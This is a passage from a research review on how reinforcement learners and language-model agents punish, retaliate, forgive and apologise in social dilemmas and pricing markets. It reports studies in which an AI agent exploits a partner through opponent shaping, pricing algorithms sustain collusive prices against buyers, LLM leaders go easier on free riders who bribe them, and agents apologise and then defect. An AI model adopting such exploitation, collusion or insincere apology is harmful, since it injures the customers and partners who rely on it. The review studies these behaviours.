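In a modified game, players could contribute 0.1 or 0.2 of a unit, as well as nothing or the whole unit. The method assigned 100% of the fine for contributing nothing, 79% for contributing 0.1, 70% for contributing 0.2 and none for contributing everything. These fines are reasonably proportional, since a player who withholds 80% of the unit gets 70% of the fine. But if the full fine were 0.7, as in the basic game, four punishers would take a total of 1.96 units from that player, who gained only 0.32 by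 withholding. A flat fine would deter the same offence, but it would not give players who withhold an incentive to withhold less.

The scale is also relative, so the worst action available always gets the full fine, even if it does little harm. The researchers themselves matched that fine to the gain from defecting in each game. The network measures harm to the agent doing the scoring, so it could count an action that benefits the group as a defection if it hurt that agent.

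The third step is the opposite of a graduated sanction because it makes punishment less likely for persistent offenders. If an agent in the public goods game never contributes, and punishment has failed in seven of eight periods, each of the other four agents punishes it with a probability of only 1/8. The expected fine is then 4 × 0.7 × 1/8, or 0.35, which is less than the 0.4 the agent gains by withholding. Giving up is sensible against an opponent that can't learn, but one that can work out the rule can hold out until its defection becomes profitable.

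The main experiments don't test this weakness, because all the agents learned together using the same method (self-play). The researchers ran each experiment only five times, with different random starting points. The agents also never chose whether to adopt the punishing rule. They learned to act in a world where everyone followed it, so second-order free riding could not occur.

### Simulations without revenge

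None of these studies shows whether learners would start feuds, and most of them make feuds impossible or unattractive. In Zhao and colleagues' model, only cooperators can punish, and they can punish only defectors. Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents decide whether to punish based on the last moves in the prisoner's dilemma, so they cannot respond to having been punished. Köster and colleagues' agents could shoot back at a punisher, but they would lose 20 points and earn no bounty. Agents in the Classifier Norm Model could also hit back. Vinitsky and colleagues did not measure revenge separately, though they note that agents sometimes attacked each other just to get berries or apples.

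APC responds only to actions in the underlying game and ignores fines. If it treated a fine as another harmful action, it could easily produce a feud. In the five-player game, one free rider reduces every other player's payoff by 0.6 units, while a full fine reduces its target's payoff by 0.7. The scoring network would rank the fine as worse than the free riding that provoked it, and the target would respond with a full fine. Each fine would be as large as the last, and when the punisher loses as much as the target, each would destroy 1.4 units. The rule for giving up on failed punishment, which made almost no difference in the ablation, might then become useful, because both agents would detect that their fines weren't working and impose them less often.

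## Learning agents that retaliate by withdrawing cooperation

Reinforcement learners seldom learn to impose useful fines, but they easily learn to withdraw cooperation, because they then no longer give up reward to cooperate. Learning to retaliate in moderation is harder, since retaliation has to be strong enough to deter defection but weak enough for both sides to recover from a mistake. Selfish learners sometimes find this balance without help, depending on which other agents are learning and how fast.

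### Two selfish learners

*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) describes two learners playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperated lost 1 unit and gave the other player 2. Each learner began with a random strategy that depended on both players' last moves, then tried small random changes and kept those that raised its own payoff. Most of the 100,000 runs ended in mutual defection, and only about 6% in mutual cooperation.

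Two selfish learners that both started by always defecting never began to cooperate, because cooperating with a partner that always defects only lowers a learner's payoff.

McAvoy and colleagues then replaced one of the two selfish agents with a learner that tried to raise the pair's total payoff when both earned about the same, and to reduce the difference when they didn't. Most pairs now cooperated, although the other agent was still selfish. The new learner cooperated occasionally at a small loss, and gradually came to cooperate only on conditions that made cooperation profitable for its partner. Measured retaliation can therefore lead selfish learners to cooperate, even though two of them rarely develop it when paired with each other.

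### A population with slow learners

Wolfe and Plotkin studied a population of 2,500 selfish learners. Each started with random values of p and q, its probabilities of cooperating after the other player cooperated and after the other player defected. A learner that cooperated gave up half as much as the other player gained, so cooperating raised its own payoff only against players whose degree of reciprocity (r) was above 1/2. At every step, each learner adjusted its p and q slightly in the direction that would most increase its average payoff against the whole population, with a learning rate setting the size of the adjustment.

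The whole population ended up defecting when every learner had a rate of 0.2, but it approached generous tit-for-tat when the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39. With these payoffs, generous tit-for-tat forgives about half of all defections, and two players using it earn about 0.499 units a round, almost the maximum of 0.4995.

Both populations first went through a phase in which nobody forgave a defection. What happened next depended on how much reciprocity was left.

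1. The random starting strategies have an average r of 0, so defecting pays and all learners lower both p and q. Fast learners soon defect almost all the time.
2. A learner surrounded by defectors rarely gets to respond to cooperation, so its p hardly affects its payoff. Forgiving a defector still costs something each time. Against a population of pure defectors, q falls 999 times as fast as p. Slow learners that still have a high p at this point therefore lose their forgiveness but keep their reciprocity.
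3. With q near zero everywhere, the population consists of defectors, players close to tit-for-tat and some in between. If enough players are close to tit-for-tat, cooperating pays on average, and eventually even the defectors raise their p.
4. Once r is above 1/2 throughout the population, forgiving pays as well. Players raise q until r has fallen back to about 1/2, where their payoffs no longer depend on how they play.

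When all learners have the same learning rate, even the most reciprocal of them enter the unforgiving phase with a lower p. Wolfe and Plotkin confirmed that this lower p was the decisive difference by changing the learning rates at the start of that phase. A population with varied rates before the change still reached generous tit-for-tat when all its learners switched to the same low rate, and a population with equal rates before the change still ended in defection when its learners switched to varied rates.

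Generous tit-for-tat is fragile, since a little more forgiveness makes defecting advantageous again. Wolfe and Plotkin moved random parts of the population away from it in 500 simulations with equal learning rates and 500 with varied rates. No learner returned to full reciprocity when the rates were equal, but all of them did in every simulation with varied rates, because slow learners again kept their reciprocity while the others defected.

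This outcome is better than in the simulations of imitators described earlier, but it requires some reciprocal players at the start because varied learning rates can preserve reciprocity but not create it. Results were also much less predictable in populations of ten, and in some games the benefit from cooperation was too small for any mixture of learning rates to work. The learners had exact information about how each small change would affect their payoff against everybody, whereas a real program would have to estimate this from a limited number of games.

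Small random disturbances also led a population to something like generous tit-for-tat, even when its members had equal rates, though two noisy learners on their own still ended in defection. Cooperation can also arise without retaliation. In Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, a moderate tendency to try different actions removed the pull towards defection in a game where cooperating kept the environment prosperous and the agents cared enough about the future.

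### Shaping what another agent learns

The learners described so far treat other players' current strategies as fixed when choosing their own next step. But an agent that raises its r above the threshold gives a selfish partner a reason to cooperate more in future. Opponent shaping means trying to exploit such effects by influencing what another agent learns.

The best-known early method is LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), from 2018. A LOLA agent accounts for how changing its own strategy will affect its partner's next learning step. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) reports that tit-for-tat emerged when LOLA agents played each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. However, the method is seriously limited because the agent has to know how its partner learns, and it ignores effects beyond the partner's next step.

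Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, obtained a similar effect with ordinary reinforcement learning. Their agents read the game's full history before each move, so they could adapt to a partner within the game. Each agent played half of its training games against another learner and half against simple programs with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, without being told which kind of partner it faced. Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with one another. Agents that trained only against another learner, or that received information about their partner at the start, ended in mutual defection.

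The researchers then reproduced the process in stages. They first trained an agent only against the simple programs, and it learned to find the best response to each within a single 100-round game. They froze this agent's settings and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort its partner, making cooperation worthwhile for the partner while keeping most of the benefit. When two extorters trained against each other, both became more cooperative.

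The earlier game, where a cooperator gives up 1 unit and the other player gains 3, shows why this can happen. Suppose an extorter never forgives a defection and returns cooperation half of the time. A partner that always cooperates gets 0.5 units a round and the extorter gets 2.5. The partner accepts this because constant defection would bring it nothing. If two such extorters meet, each returns only half of the other's cooperation, so cooperation dies out and both get nothing. Each has an r of 1/2, above the threshold of 1/3, so each could raise its payoff by cooperating more, which puts pressure on two agents that can adapt to concede.

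Garcia Segura and colleagues studied a case where only one side can apply this pressure. They used reinforcement learning to train two copies of a small language model to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. One copy, the ordinary learner, updated its strategy after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after five games, so it could learn how its play in one game affected its partner in the next.

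The shaper earned 3.96 units a round and its partner 0.10, whereas two ordinary learners earned 1 unit each by defecting. During training, the shaper first cooperated often, then cut back sharply to a level that still kept its partner cooperating. After a while, it gradually withdrew most of its remaining cooperation. The partner kept cooperating because it had learned to do so and failed to unlearn it. Extortion in the usual sense can't explain this, since the partner could have secured at least 1 unit a round by always defecting.

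These results are compatible, since Weis and colleagues also found one-sided exploitation when they froze one of the agents. Mutual pressure seems to produce cooperation only when both agents can adapt and influence each other. The same shaping method can also be benign. When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's rewards so that the shaper gained most from mutual cooperation, its partner earned 2.86 units a round. They tested only one small model, and its agents chose single letters and couldn't negotiate. Weis and colleagues mainly measured how often agents cooperated, so it's unclear how severely those agents would respond to an isolated defection.

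### When agents disagree about what is fair

The prisoner's dilemma has one obvious cooperative outcome. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies games with several cooperative outcomes, where the players prefer different ones. In the simplest, two players each choose between two options. If both choose the first, one player gets 4 units and the other gets 1. If both choose the second, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing. The first option produces the larger total and the second is better for the worse-off player, so a reasonable designer could train an agent to prefer either.

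Agents trained separately on different principles often failed to agree in this game, but they didn't treat the disagreement as defection. They sometimes did treat it as defection in a more complex game, where two agents moved around a grid collecting coins. The pair earned most by always collecting shared coins together, although this benefited one agent more than the other. A fairer arrangement let the agent that benefited less sometimes take a coin for itself. The agents used a form of tit-for-tat that switched to punishment when the other agent departed from the cooperative plan they had learned, so they punished some moves that followed the other principle.

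Cooperation fell only slightly when separately trained agents followed the same principle, but sharply when they followed different ones. In laboratory games, too, feuds were more common when more than one contribution rule was plausible. The agents punished each other without anger or pride, so disagreement about the rule is enough to cause punishment. Milder retaliation would limit the damage from each misreading but would not stop the agents from misreading each other.

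Stastny and colleagues therefore gave agents a list of acceptable principles. If the other agent's conduct fits a principle on the list, the agent chooses again at random from its own list. The agent punishes only conduct that fits no principle on its list. In the option-choosing game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists shared no principles.

This tolerance makes agents less likely to punish by mistake but easier to exploit. If an agent accepts either principle and its partner accepts only one, the agent will end up following the partner's principle, even if it gets less that way. The experiments also make the problem easier than it might be in practice, since the agents knew each other's rewards and the researchers supplied the list of principles.

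### When the norm is a high price

Two sellers that both charge high prices are cooperating at their customers' expense. Either can defect by charging less, and the other can retaliate by lowering its own price. If algorithms learn to retaliate this way, they may keep prices high without any agreement between the firms that use them.

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported that simple Q-learners retaliate by withdrawing cooperation. In each period, two simulated sellers each chose one of 15 prices, knowing only the prices both had charged in the previous period. Prices settled well above the competitive level, at which neither seller could gain in a single period by changing its price alone. The researchers then forced one seller to undercut the other for one period. The rival also cut its price, and both prices returned to their earlier levels over the next few periods. Calvano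 and colleagues interpreted this as a punishment followed by a return to cooperation.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the test with 1,024 pairs of Q-learners. On average, their prices settled about two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, which would maximise the sellers' joint profit. When one seller was forced to cut its price, the other lowered its own in 1,013 pairs, and both returned to their earlier prices or price cycle in 1,006. Undercutting for one period was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

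They confirmed the original pattern but dispute that it shows real deterrence. They froze the algorithms' strategies and ran further tests on them. Those tests are easier to judge by comparison with an algorithm whose punishment does deter.

Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, used a pricing algorithm that had learned its rule by playing against other algorithms. In their market, 60 buyers each pay up to 4 units and buy from the cheaper seller, or divide equally if prices match. The algorithm charges 4 if both sellers charged 4 in the last round, or if both charged 1. Otherwise it charges 1. Two sellers charging 4 earn 120 each per round. A seller that undercuts to 3 earns 180, but then only 30 in the next round, when both charge 1. Repeated undercutting therefore earns an average of 105 per round, less than the 120 from staying at 4.

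| Test | Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's Q-learners | An algorithm that does deter |
|---|---|---|
| Force one price up instead of down | The rival cut its price in 960 of 1,024 pairs | Also cuts its price |
| Start from every possible combination of last prices | All lead back to the same price or cycle in 914 pairs | All lead back to 4 |
| Play a seller that punishes undercutting forever | 77% of agents undercut it within four periods | Keeps charging 4 |
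| Calculate the most profitable plan against the frozen rival | An average gain of 17.5% | No gain |

The right-hand column follows from Normann and colleagues' rule, assuming that copies of the algorithm play each other in the second test and that play starts at the high price in the third. It shows that the first two tests can't distinguish real deterrence from an accidental pattern. A rule can respond to every departure from the agreed price, upward or downward, and still make undercutting unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that punishment needn't be selective, but they rely heavily on the second test.

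Their algorithms' behaviour towards a seller that never forgives is more revealing. The agents gave up high prices that this seller would have maintained, so they had evidently not learned to respect threats in general. They also did badly with partners from other training runs. The average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price. But a threat that works only between two particular agents could still deter both of them, so this evidence is inconclusive too.

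The direct test of deterrence is whether an agent can gain by switching to its most profitable plan. With 15 prices for each seller, there are only 225 combinations of last prices, so the researchers could calculate the best response to each rival with its strategy frozen. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were playing that response. Many agents could therefore gain from a longer plan, even though a single price cut usually lost them money. The agents had little experience of most price combinations, and their partners often responded to those combinations haphazardly.

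Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because the algorithms never try the plans that would be more profitable. As an algorithm makes fewer random choices during training, it sees fewer combinations of prices and stops learning about the rest. They also cite a study in which algorithms that could not punish reached high prices. Their case is strong for Q-learners in this market, though the 17.5% gain assumes that the undercutting seller knows its rival's whole strategy and that the rival has stopped learning. When they trained five further pairs until their strategies stopped changing, as Calvano and colleagues had done, the average gain was 10.4%.

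### A study that found punishment

Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Frick used soft actor-critic, a newer method based on neural networks that can choose any price within a range. It also learns faster, taking about 50,000 periods, while Q-learners need around a million. If prices changed every hour, that would be nearly six years instead of more than a century.

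Frick ran 100 simulations with two sellers. At the end of training, profits were on average about 30% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. Frick then stopped the learning, forced one seller to undercut the other for one period, and compared its profits over 100 periods with what it would otherwise have earned. The price cut was unprofitable in 36% of the simulations. In all of these, the rival responded with a lower price, and both prices then gradually recovered.

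Frick found punishment in all of the simulations that remained after excluding those in which undercutting paid. Undercutting a high price normally pays unless the rival responds, so this result partly reflects how Frick chose the simulations and isn't evidence that punishment emerges in every simulation. About 20% of the excluded simulations also showed some punishment, but it was too weak to deter undercutting.

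Passing the test also does not necessarily mean that a seller's rival would punish undercutting. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level, undercutting was unprofitable in 41% of cases, more than at the end of training. A seller has little to gain by undercutting a price that is already competitive, whether or not its rival would punish it. When undercutting was profitable, the gain was usually only hundredths of a percent, partly because it was averaged over many periods. A seller that earned 2% more in one period and the same as before in the other 99 would show an average gain of only 0.02%.

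Frick also tested longer price cuts and found that 83% of those that were unprofitable for one period remained unprofitable when the seller kept its price down for five. This makes the deterrence more convincing, but only Lopes de Moraes and De Losso searched for the best possible plan, a test that the Q-learners failed. The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest, because both found algorithms that deter a simple price cut.

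In one of Frick's simulations, both sellers gradually returned to their usual prices after a small departure from them, but settled permanently near the competitive price after a large one. The response depended on the size of the departure, but it jumped from forgiveness to permanent punishment instead of rising in proportion. Other simulations had either one or two prices to which the sellers might return.

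Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. Frick cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by almost a third when both a station and its nearby competitors adopted pricing algorithms, but didn't change significantly when only one station did. This is a good reason to worry about the effect on buyers, but higher margins alone don't show whether the algorithms would punish a price cut.

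People can also undermine an algorithm that does punish. Normann and colleagues had 300 participants play five repeated pricing games, in three groups of 100. One group set prices without help, another could hand over their pricing to the algorithm for a whole game, and the third could use its recommendations but override them. Prices in the first game were highest in the group that could hand over control, but by the last game they were highest in the group without the algorithm. The algorithm's punishment would deter a patient, calculating seller, but participants often overrode its recommendations or undercut its prices, and fewer of them used it over time.

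### Training agents not to retaliate

If punishment keeps prices high, removing it should lower them. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* with CURB, a method that makes two changes to how an algorithm learns.

The first is a penalty for reacting to the other seller's price cuts. CURB compares how often an agent chooses each price when the other seller has cut its price and when it has not. The more these frequencies differ, the more reward the agent loses. In a game with only two actions, this difference is the size of r, so the penalty directly discourages reciprocity.

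With the penalty alone, two sellers might still always charge high prices and never react to each other. CURB therefore also gives each agent invented experiences in which it undercuts the other seller and suffers no retaliation, so that undercutting looks more profitable.

Sivachandran and Paleja tested CURB on Q-learners in the same kind of market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Without CURB, profits were 88% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. With the invented experiences and a large enough penalty, profits fell to 0.3% of the way. A very small penalty had almost no effect. The penalty alone partly reduced collusion, and the invented experiences alone barely changed it.

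These results fit both sides of the dispute over deterrence. The invented experiences may have failed on their own because real price cuts still brought retaliation, which suggests that retaliation helped keep prices high. But if nothing else kept them high, a penalty strong enough to stop retaliation should have been enough to bring them down. The penalty may have been too small to remove all retaliation, so its partial success doesn't prove that something else also kept prices high. The full method could work even if Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right, because it gives algorithms experience of undercutting that they would otherwise lack.

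Sivachandran and Paleja prove that, with a large enough penalty, two learners can't settle in an equilibrium that depends on punishment. Their proof doesn't guarantee competitive prices, and it assumes that the method can recognise a defection with reasonable accuracy. In the experiments, they counted any price below the median of recent prices as a defection.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's results suggest a different remedy, separating algorithms that have learned together. When they did this with the algorithms' strategies frozen, prices fell sharply. But the benefit may be temporary if the algorithms keep learning. When Calvano and colleagues re-paired their Q-learners, the sellers' profits fell from 85% to about 20% of the way to the monopoly level, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods.

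Discouraging retaliation could do harm when the retaliation enforces a norm that benefits everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish partner does best by defecting against an agent with an r of 0. CURB lets its designer choose which conduct counts as defection. It could in principle discourage sellers from punishing price cuts while leaving other agents free to withdraw cooperation from free riders, but the designer would have to decide in advance which norms deserve protection.

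## Language-model agents that punish, retaliate and apologise

Unlike reinforcement learners, language-model agents can fine, threaten and apologise sensibly from the first round. Researchers have tested them in many of the same games as people. The models differ so much that few findings hold for all of them, but fines have generally done less for cooperation than they did in the more successful human groups.

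### Choosing whether to live with fines

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. Each round, every agent joined either a group whose members could fine and reward one another or a group without sanctions, and then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into that group's pool. The pool grew by 60% and its members shared it equally. Agents had another 20 tokens for the sanctioning stage, where a token spent on a fine took three from the target and a token spent on a reward gave the target one. Everyone earned 40 tokens a round if nobody contributed, and 52 if everybody contributed everything.

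The table includes results from a 2006 experiment with people by Gürerk and colleagues, which served as the model for this one.

| Players | Average contribution | Choices of the group with sanctions | Fines per reward | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
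| o3-mini (high effort) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, contributed less than conventional models. The o1 models free-rode, meaning they contributed five tokens or fewer, in more than half of their decisions. The four conventional models never did, and they averaged 14 to 19 tokens. Three of them relied almost entirely on rewards, and the fourth, GPT-4o-mini, imposed one fine for every two rewards, whereas people fined more than they rewarded.

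Some reasoning models did badly because they punished too much. Each token contributed adds 0.6 tokens to the group's earnings, so the o3-mini agents in the table would have earned about 47.5 tokens a round if nobody had fined anyone. They earned 37, less than they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. Rewards only move tokens between agents, so fines must explain the loss. GPT-4o agents contributed about one token more, rarely fined anyone, and earned 48.

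These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later evidence suggests that reasoning doesn't always harm cooperation. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, simulated a fishery whose users could give up some of their own payoff to punish one another. When fish reproduced quickly, groups of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lasted longer than groups of any of the six other models. The researchers tested removing punishment only with simple rule-following agents, whose fish stock then collapsed sooner, so the experiment doesn't show whether punishment helped the language models.

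### When the option to fine lowers contributions

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) directly tests the effect of fines by comparing the same models with and without them. The comparison covers twelve small open-weight models and is part of SILICA, a set of classic experiments with published human results as a benchmark. The models play a standard public goods game with four players and ten rounds, in which each point spent on a fine removes three points from the player fined.

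In four of the nine models with enough data, the option to fine other agents lowered contributions in the last round, by as much as 53% of the endowment. Models that spent more on fines tended to have larger falls in contributions (rank correlation of −0.84 across eleven models). Two models never fined anyone, and their contributions did not change. The correlation doesn't prove that fines caused the falls, since agents may also have fined more because contributions were falling.

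Many of these models contributed so much without punishment that fines could improve little. People usually contribute less as a game without punishment goes on, but seven of the eleven models with complete data contributed more. Gemma 2, for example, went from contributing half of its endowment to contributing 99%. When almost everyone contributes, most fines hit contributors. The median model spent 2.5 points per agent per round on fines, which removed another 7.5 from the targets. The total loss of 10 points is close to the 12 per agent that full cooperation adds.

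*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) found a similar but smaller effect in six sizes of the open-weight model Qwen 2.5. Sizes are in billions of parameters. A positive number in the last column means that agents who contributed more received more punishment, and a negative number means they received less.

| Model size | Final contribution without fines (out of 20) | With fines | Change | Punishment received per extra token contributed |
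|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

Teo compares these changes with a rise of about 12 tokens in people. That is a demanding standard, because punishment did not raise average contributions in cities such as Athens and Muscat. But the models had room to improve, and several mostly punished the wrong agents. Only the largest clearly punished low contributors more.

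The antisocial punishment in these groups does not look like revenge. An agent that was punished more in one round was hardly more likely to punish in the next, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.12. At two of the sizes, agents were already punishing high contributors in the first round, before anyone had a reason for revenge. However, the rules kept punishers anonymous, so an agent could not retaliate against the one that had fined it. These results are therefore weak evidence that the models would not feud if they knew who had punished them.

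Teo's results also depend on the word the prompt uses for a fine. With the 14-billion model, final contributions averaged 10.7 tokens when the prompt used the word "punishment" and 5.9 when it described assigning "points", although the payoffs were identical. With the 7-billion model, using the word "fee" raised contributions slightly above the level without fines. The program that read the agents' answers also recorded zero punishment whenever it couldn't find a number, so the agents may have punished more than the data show.

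Fines can work among language models much as they do among people. *Bias Cascade* (2026), a study of social simulations, describes a run in which contributions fell from 46% to zero without punishment, but rose from 49% to 56% with it and stayed there, although no agent punished again after the initial fines. This is a single run that the study presents as a success, so it shows only that this outcome is possible.

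### Messages, leaders and bribes

Communication helped human groups in both the 14-feature study and Ostrom's laboratory games, but it had a mixed effect in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025). Four larger open models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B, played ten rounds with fines in the same group. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered average payoffs from 184 tokens to 128. Extra contributions always increase the group's total in this game, so the agents must have lost more to additional punishment than they gained by contributing more. Madmoun and Lahlou report that agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

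When the pool multiplied contributions by 4 instead of 1.6, agents with messages contributed everything and earned slightly more than agents without them. But with four players and a multiplier of 4, each token returns exactly one token to its contributor. Since contributing doesn't reduce an agent's own payoff, this version provides little evidence about whether messages can solve a real dilemma.

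In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) gave one agent in each group of five, the leader, the power to fine the others. They ran 4,320 games of 15 rounds with newer commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Fines did not reduce the leader's own payoff, which removes second-order free riding, but in some games members could offer the leader a bribe. The leader could take the money and still fine the member who paid it. GPT-5.6 Luna leaders nevertheless imposed smaller fines on free riders who offered bribes, even when instructed to put the group's earnings first.

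Claude Haiku 5.5 agents rarely offered bribes, but the leaders set fines so badly that they eroded the gains from cooperation. Fines can easily do this under the game's payoffs. Each member received 10 points a round. In the version with the lowest return, each contributed point gave 0.3 points to each of the five players. A member therefore gained 7 points by withholding everything, and the smallest whole-number fine that would deter this was 8. But a member's full contribution added only 5 points to the group's total, so one deterrent fine removed more points than that member's cooperation added in a round. In the version with the highest return, a fine of 4 was enough and full contribution added 25 points.

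Baltaji and Varshney also tried publishing a record of past contributions, offers to the leader and fines. This had mixed effects in ordinary groups. When one member always free-rode and offered the leader a minimal bribe, publishing the record significantly lowered the group's earnings. Members may have contributed less once they saw a free rider escape punishment.

### Rules that agents write for themselves

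If fines work badly when agents improvise them, a group might do better by agreeing on rules first. Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, compared two ways of producing rules for six agents running on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model. In the first, the agents proposed and voted on rules every ten rounds. In the second, which the researchers call evolution, a search program generated many sets of rules before the game, tested them in simulations and kept improving those that scored best.

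In the public goods game, the evolved rules required agents to contribute all 10 of their tokens and to spend 1 token punishing anyone who contributed less. Groups with these rules scored 0.47 on a measure combining productivity, survival and harm, compared with 0.38 for groups that voted on their rules and 0.34 for groups with no rules.

The evolved penalty was severe and did not depend on the size of the offence. With six players and a multiplier of 1.5, an agent gains 0.75 tokens for each token it withholds. If all five others follow the rule, the agent loses 15 tokens whether it withholds one token or all ten. This penalty deters every shortfall, but it would cause large losses if agents sometimes contributed too little by mistake.

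None of the 30 groups that wrote their own rules proposed that agents pay to punish one another. Niranjani and colleagues think that self-governing groups are reluctant to impose sanctions on their own members. But only ten of the 30 groups were playing the public goods game, and some rules did include penalties, such as 5% for contributing less than a minimum. The agents seem to have preferred administrative fines, though they did not settle who would enforce them. An overseer also eliminated the poorest player every ten rounds. This gave agents a reason to avoid peer punishment, since both paying to punish and being punished made an agent more likely to be eliminated.

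The evolved rules did worst when the researchers changed the game so that the pool shrank contributions by a quarter. The agents kept contributing everything and threatening to punish those that didn't, even though contributing now reduced the group's total. These groups scored 0.48, compared with 0.54 for groups that voted on their rules and 0.51 for groups with none. This is a small example of Boyd and Richerson's point that punishment can sustain harmful norms.

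### What agents do after a betrayal

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) staged a betrayal to see whether an agent would retaliate and then stop. Two agents running on Google's Gemini Pro repeatedly chose how much to produce, knowing that higher total output would reduce what both earned per unit. They began at 5 units each, where neither could gain by changing its output alone, and gradually settled at 3.75 each, which gives the highest joint profit under the game's formula. The researchers then made one agent produce 5.625 units, the output that would earn it the most if the other stayed at 3.75. The other raised its output to 5. When the researchers cut the betrayer's output to 2.5, the other agent returned to 3.75.

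| Situation | Victim's output | Betrayer's output | Victim's profit | Betrayer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 3.75 | 3.75 | 28.1 | 28.1 |
| Betrayal without a response | 3.75 | 5.625 | 21.1 | 31.6 |
| Retaliation | 5 | 5.625 | 21.9 | 24.6 |
| Betrayer makes amends | 3.75 | 2.5 | 32.8 | 21.9 |

The victim raised its output by two-thirds as much as the betrayer had, which was enough to make continued betrayal less profitable than cooperation. The theory of retaliation recommends this kind of response, strong enough to deter but smaller than the offence. Yao and colleagues describe the response as proportional, but they report only one size of betrayal, so the result doesn't show whether a smaller offence would have brought a smaller response.

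Instead of just returning to the cooperative amount of 3.75, the betrayer produced less, accepting a lower profit and letting the victim earn more, as a contrite player would. The test doesn't show whether the victim would have forgiven a betrayer that simply went back to 3.75. The instructions may also explain some of the behaviour. In a related bidding game, the prompt for cooperative play included instructions to match a cooperative opponent and punish an exploitative one.

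Agents did not always retaliate when they could. In the bidding game, one agent kept its bid at 0.1 after seeing its opponent bid 0.2 and get twice as much of the resource. It wrote in its reasoning that it was already earning 0.57, up from 0.50 at the start, and that both would earn 0.90 if the opponent also bid 0.1. Here too, the prompt had suggested giving the opponent time to notice a cooperative signal.

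Gupta and colleagues point out that complex scenarios, such as simulated wars and diplomatic crises, often depend on layered prompts and engineered incentives, which make it hard to isolate the cause of the agents' behaviour. An agent that escalates while playing a wartime leader may be acting out the role it was given. This makes escalation harder to study in these scenarios, even though the stakes are higher and the agents have more ways to respond.

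### Apologies and compensation

An apology could end a conflict sooner if the victim believes the offender will cooperate and the offender then does. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four commercial models in a prisoner's dilemma. The researchers told two copies of the same model how the previous round had ended. Each copy decided whether to apologise, saw the other's decision and message, and then chose whether to cooperate.

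The payoffs were penalties, so lower numbers were better. In the standard version, both players got 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator got 10. In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also take over some of the other's penalty as compensation. The table shows what happened after one agent defected against a cooperator and then apologised.

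| Model | Offender cooperated next | Victim cooperated next | Offers of compensation | Average amount | Both cooperated after compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 3 of 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 8 of 8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 1 of 30 |

In the experiment without compensation (the first two columns of percentages), GPT-5.5 and Gemini offenders almost always cooperated after apologising, but about a third of GPT-5.5 victims and half of Gemini victims defected. This resembles contrite tit-for-tat, in which the offender cooperates while the victim retaliates once. The experiment ended after that choice, so it's unclear whether the pair would then have resumed cooperation or started a feud.

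After mutual defection, both copies of GPT-5.5 and of Gemini almost always apologised and cooperated, so two copies of either model would probably end a feud quickly. The researchers did not test mixed pairs, where one model might apologise and the other defect. Mistral, for instance, often apologised and then defected. It even apologised after the other player had exploited it. In all 30 such cases without a record of earlier rounds, both agents apologised and then defected.

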